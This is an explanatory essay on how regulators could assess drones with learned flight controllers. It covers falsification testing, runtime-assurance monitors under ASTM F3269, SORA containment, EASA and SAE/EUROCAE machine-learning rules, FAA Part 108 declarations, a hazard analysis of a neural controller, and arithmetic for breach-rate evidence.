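The SBFT workshop on search-based and fuzz testing has run a competition for programs that generate drone tests. In the 2024 round, the programs placed boxes around the route of a simulated PX4 drone with obstacle avoidance, and earned points when the drone hit a box or passed within 1.5 m of one. They found arrangements that made the drone crash. Replacing the boxes with no-fly zones would make the contest directly useful to aviation authorities.

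Falsification doesn't measure how often a controller breaks a rule, because the search program picks the test conditions and may pick ones that occur once in a century. A search that finds no breaches is also hard to interpret, since the program may not have tried the conditions that cause them. One way to test the search is to plant a known fault, such as a controller that brakes weakly only between 17.0 and 17.5 m/s, and see whether the search finds it. If a manufacturer's search misses most of the planted faults, its failure to find others is very little evidence of compliance.

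### Runtime assurance and containment

Aviation authorities and standards bodies disagree about which part of the drone evidence of compliance should cover. Two of their methods, ASTM F3269 and the containment rules in Europe's SORA, focus on keeping the drone within limits, whatever controls it.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) offers runtime assurance "as an alternative to design-time assurance" for an unassured complex function. The standard is still active, and ASTM says in the introduction that it can also cover off-the-shelf functions whose developers did not follow traditional aerospace standards. A neural network loaded from a memory card seems to fit that description well.

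The components of the runtime assurance system, including the monitor, must still meet the assurance level set by a safety assessment, according to the scope clause that AI Standards Hub lists for ASTM F3269. If entering a zone could cause a serious accident, engineers have to develop the monitor as carefully as any other software that could cause one. The paper *ASTM F3269* explains the reasoning behind the revision that led to the current edition. It was written by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including engineers from the FAA, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center. The revision dropped "unmanned" from the standard's title, so the practice is no longer only for drones.

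European operators need a risk assessment for flights too risky for the EU's "open" category. They usually follow the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), written by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. EASA adopted version 2.5 in a decision published on 29 September 2025.

*Containment* is the part of SORA that deals with a drone leaving its approved volume. The operator works out the *adjacent area*, which extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at its maximum speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. A drone with a top speed of 15 m/s could cover 2.7 km in that time, so the 5 km minimum applies. At 40 m/s, the distance is 7.2 km. The evidence has to be stronger for larger drones and for adjacent areas with more people in them.

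SORA has three levels of containment. At the lowest, the operator must show that no probable single failure would take the drone out of its operational volume. At the strictest, no single failure, probable or not, may take it beyond the buffer around that volume. Any software whose errors could directly take it past the buffer must follow a development standard that the authority accepts. If the drone leaves its operational volume, the flight must end immediately.

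A learned controller that can fly the drone out of the buffer by itself would be a single point of failure. The practical solution is an independent system that can end the flight. The operator then has to supply evidence about that system, but needs much less evidence about the controller.

Containment protects people and aircraft outside the approved volume, but it does not enforce no-fly zones inside it. If the volume surrounds a prison, a drone could fly over the prison without leaving the volume. The operator has to exclude the prison from the volume or give the monitor a separate keep-out zone.

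### EASA's rules for machine learning

EASA is also writing rules about the learned software itself. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal on trustworthy AI. It wrote the proposal in response to the EU's AI Act and intends it to become a framework for all of aviation.

EASA's proposal doesn't yet cover most learned flight controllers. It covers only supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA plans to add reinforcement learning later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. It is also limited to AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2). A drone that flies itself with nobody ready to intervene would be Level 3, which EASA calls advanced automation.

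Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments on the proposal closed in March and that EASA still had to respond to them in September 2026. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

EASA's draft guidance is ahead of its rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper on AI that adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 AI. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August. A concept paper is technical guidance, so a manufacturer can use it to prepare but can't yet rely on it for approval.

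For a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) set out questions to ask anyone who wants approval for an AI system. For a drone, the most useful ones are:

- Where are the limits of the system's intended use, and what should nobody use it for?
- Does the evidence cover abnormal and borderline conditions as well as normal ones?
- How will the operator detect declining performance after the system enters service?
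- Who remains responsible for a decision when the automation is advanced?

These are sensible questions, but they include no numbers. A manufacturer could answer the second with 300 flights in strong wind or with 30,000, and the authority would have to decide whether that was enough. EASA's principle is that the evidence should be proportionate to the risk and to how far people rely on the AI.

### The SAE and EUROCAE standard

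SAE International, an American engineering body, and EUROCAE have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Its main project is a standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, for systems that include machine learning in crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The committee starts from the premise that a trained model, unlike conventional software, has no source code that engineers can trace to requirements.

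The first issue will cover only models that are trained by supervised learning and stop learning before they enter service, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's August presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It also excludes the most critical functions. Aviation grades software by the harm its failure could cause, from level A for catastrophic failures to level E for failures with no effect on safety. The first issue goes no higher than level C, so a manufacturer can't use it if the safety assessment requires level A or B.

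A network trained by reinforcement learning, like Delft's racing controller, is therefore outside the first issue. RAPTOR is a harder case because only its teacher policies were trained by reinforcement learning, and its final network was trained to imitate them. Imitation is a form of supervised learning, so a manufacturer could argue that the final network qualifies. Accepting that argument would defeat the purpose of the limit, because the final network can inherit any flaw the teachers share. The committee should apply the limit to the teachers as well.

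The standard's schedule has slipped. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee still hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114 now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning has a target of June 2027, and rules for reinforcement learning would come in a later issue of the standard.

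*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building safety arguments about machine learning, to systems trained by reinforcement learning. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. A drone manufacturer could follow the same process, but would need new evidence about wind, height and braking.

### Declarations under Part 108

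The proposed American rule for flights beyond visual line of sight would rely more on manufacturers' own statements. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) explains that manufacturers would not need a type certificate, which the FAA traditionally issues after examining an aircraft's design. They would instead submit a *declaration of compliance* stating that the drone meets industry standards that the FAA has accepted. This process would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (599 kg).

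The value of a declaration as evidence depends on those standards. In March 2025, ASTM began revising one candidate, a standard for drone software, for flights beyond visual line of sight (*Revision of F3201-24 Standard Practice for Ensuring Dependability of Software*, 2025). Part 108 is not yet final, so nobody can make a declaration under it.

Declarations are quick and suit features that a manufacturer can measure on a test bench, such as weight or radio signal strength. They suit learned controllers less well, because a manufacturer that declares a breach rate below 1 in 100,000 has chosen its own test routes, judged its own simulator and decided which flights to leave out.

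The FAA could reduce this problem without returning to type certificates. It could require each declaration to give the number of approaches to a zone, the number of breaches, the weakest braking measured and the range of winds. It could also require a fingerprint of the policy file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The drone would check its policy file against the fingerprint before take-off and would not fly with a policy that the declaration doesn't cover.

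Asking for better evidence at the start would be faster and less expensive than punishing the operator after each breach, though people who favour operator responsibility may think it excessive because the operator answers for any breach. A fleet that makes 2,000 flights a day and breaches a zone once in 10,000 flights would enter one every five days on average.

### A hazard analysis of a neural controller

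Engineers use a hazard analysis to look for ways the drone could fail, because a flight record can't show whether they have thought of them all. Hobbs and colleagues did a detailed one for a neural network with a runtime monitor, using *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA). They listed the accidents to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, and diagrammed every command and report in the system. For each one, they asked what would happen if it was wrong, missing, too early, too late, too long, or too short.

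Their example is a planned flight test called Have Leash. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning would steer a modified F-16 or a Learjet into formation behind a piloted aircraft, over a test range in California. A monitor based on control barrier functions would correct any command that led towards a collision or out of the range. A safety pilot on board would be ready to take over. The analysis divides the work of keeping the aircraft inside the range as follows.

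| Part of the system | Duty at the boundary | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | None | It may command a turn out of the range |
| Runtime monitor | Correct any command that would take the aircraft out | It may have a wrong position, act late or fail without noticing |
| Envelope monitor | None; it checks speed, angle of attack and similar limits | The aircraft can leave the range without exceeding any of them |
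| Cockpit interface | Check that the aircraft has enough room before the test starts | Someone may enter the wrong boundary |
| Safety pilot | Take over if the monitor fails | The pilot may be distracted, overloaded or unconscious |

Only one of the system's two monitors protects the boundary, and if it fails, the pilot is the only backup. When the runtime monitor detects its own fault, it has to send an error signal that automatically gives the pilot control. A delivery drone has no pilot on board, so its designers would need to replace that step with a fallback controller or a parachute. If the monitor fails without detecting the fault, it sends no error signal, and someone or something else has to notice that the aircraft is leaving the range.

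Hobbs and colleagues also listed 14 general scenarios that could lead to a hazard. Nine of them could take the aircraft out of its permitted airspace, including a loss of satellite positioning, a loss of communication and a hijacking. Most of the nine could happen even if the neural network worked perfectly. In the diagram, the network, both monitors and the pilot all receive the same position reports, so one wrong report could give every computer the wrong position at once, although the pilot can also look out of the window.

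The analysis led to practical rules that a drone could adopt. The interface must not start a test if the aircraft is too close to the boundary to turn away. The crew can change the boundary during a flight only while the pilot is flying. A drone that receives new zones mid-flight could follow the second rule by handing control to its fallback controller and hovering while it loads the new map.

The analysis does not show that the system is safe. It covers only a planned test in daylight and good weather, with no hostile interference, and it leaves the designers to decide how often the monitor may miss a dangerous command or correct a harmless one. Hobbs and colleagues intended to use the results in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. A regulator can use such an argument to find claims that lack evidence, and would soon notice the missing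 error rates.

### Whether evidence about the monitor is enough

The main disagreement is over whether evidence about the monitor can replace evidence about the learned controller. Supporters of runtime assurance think it can, and F3269 is based on that idea. EASA's rules for machine learning suggest otherwise. In its paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA states that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". The SAE and EUROCAE standard also focuses on how engineers develop the model.

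EASA lets an aviation company use an AI tool without formally qualifying it if someone fully and independently checks the tool's output. This principle is similar to runtime assurance, but the condition is hard for a drone to meet because its monitor checks only some consequences of each command. For example, a geofence monitor that keeps a drone out of a prison's airspace does not necessarily stop the controller from flying it into a tree.

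For a no-fly zone alone, a regulator can compare the two kinds of evidence with some arithmetic. The drone enters the zone when the controller needs correcting and the monitor fails to correct it, so

breach rate = interventions needed per flight × monitor failures per intervention.

Engineers can test the monitor separately by replacing the network with a script that always flies towards the zone. Hobbs and colleagues planned such tests. The table shows how many tests without a breach support a combined rate of 1 breach in 100,000 flights.

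| Controller's record | Clean controller flights | Monitor failures allowed | Clean monitor tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Needs correcting on fewer than 1 flight in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,300 |
| Needs correcting on fewer than 1 flight in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 3,300 |

Evidence about the monitor can therefore replace evidence about the controller, but only with far more testing. Just 300 flights of evidence about the controller cut the total by about 99 per cent. (Each bound has 95 per cent confidence, so both hold with at least 90 per cent confidence.) The manufacturer can also keep the monitor's record when it retrains the network. With the middle row of the table, it would have to repeat only 300 flights, which the fleet of 100 drones could make in under four hours.

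The calculation fails if the scripted tests are easier than real emergencies. If the network mostly needs correcting in strong gusts, and the monitor mostly fails in strong gusts, tests in calm air will make the monitor look far too reliable. The engineers should use falsification to find the conditions in which the network goes wrong, then test the monitor under those conditions.

Position errors are a worse problem because neither record shows them. If a faulty position takes the drone into a zone once in 10,000 flights, the breach rate is already ten times the target. The monitor doesn't intervene on those flights, so the controller's record shows no problem. The regulator should insist on an independent measurement of the drone's position during the tests, and on a separate position source for the monitor in service.

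With those conditions, a regulator could reasonably approve a drone on strong evidence about its monitor and modest evidence about its controller. It should also make the approval depend on how often the monitor intervenes in service. If the approval is based on one intervention per 1,000 flights, a fleet making 2,000 flights a day would average about two interventions a day. Ten or more in one day would happen by chance only about once in 20,000 days, so the operator should ground the new policy and find out what has changed.
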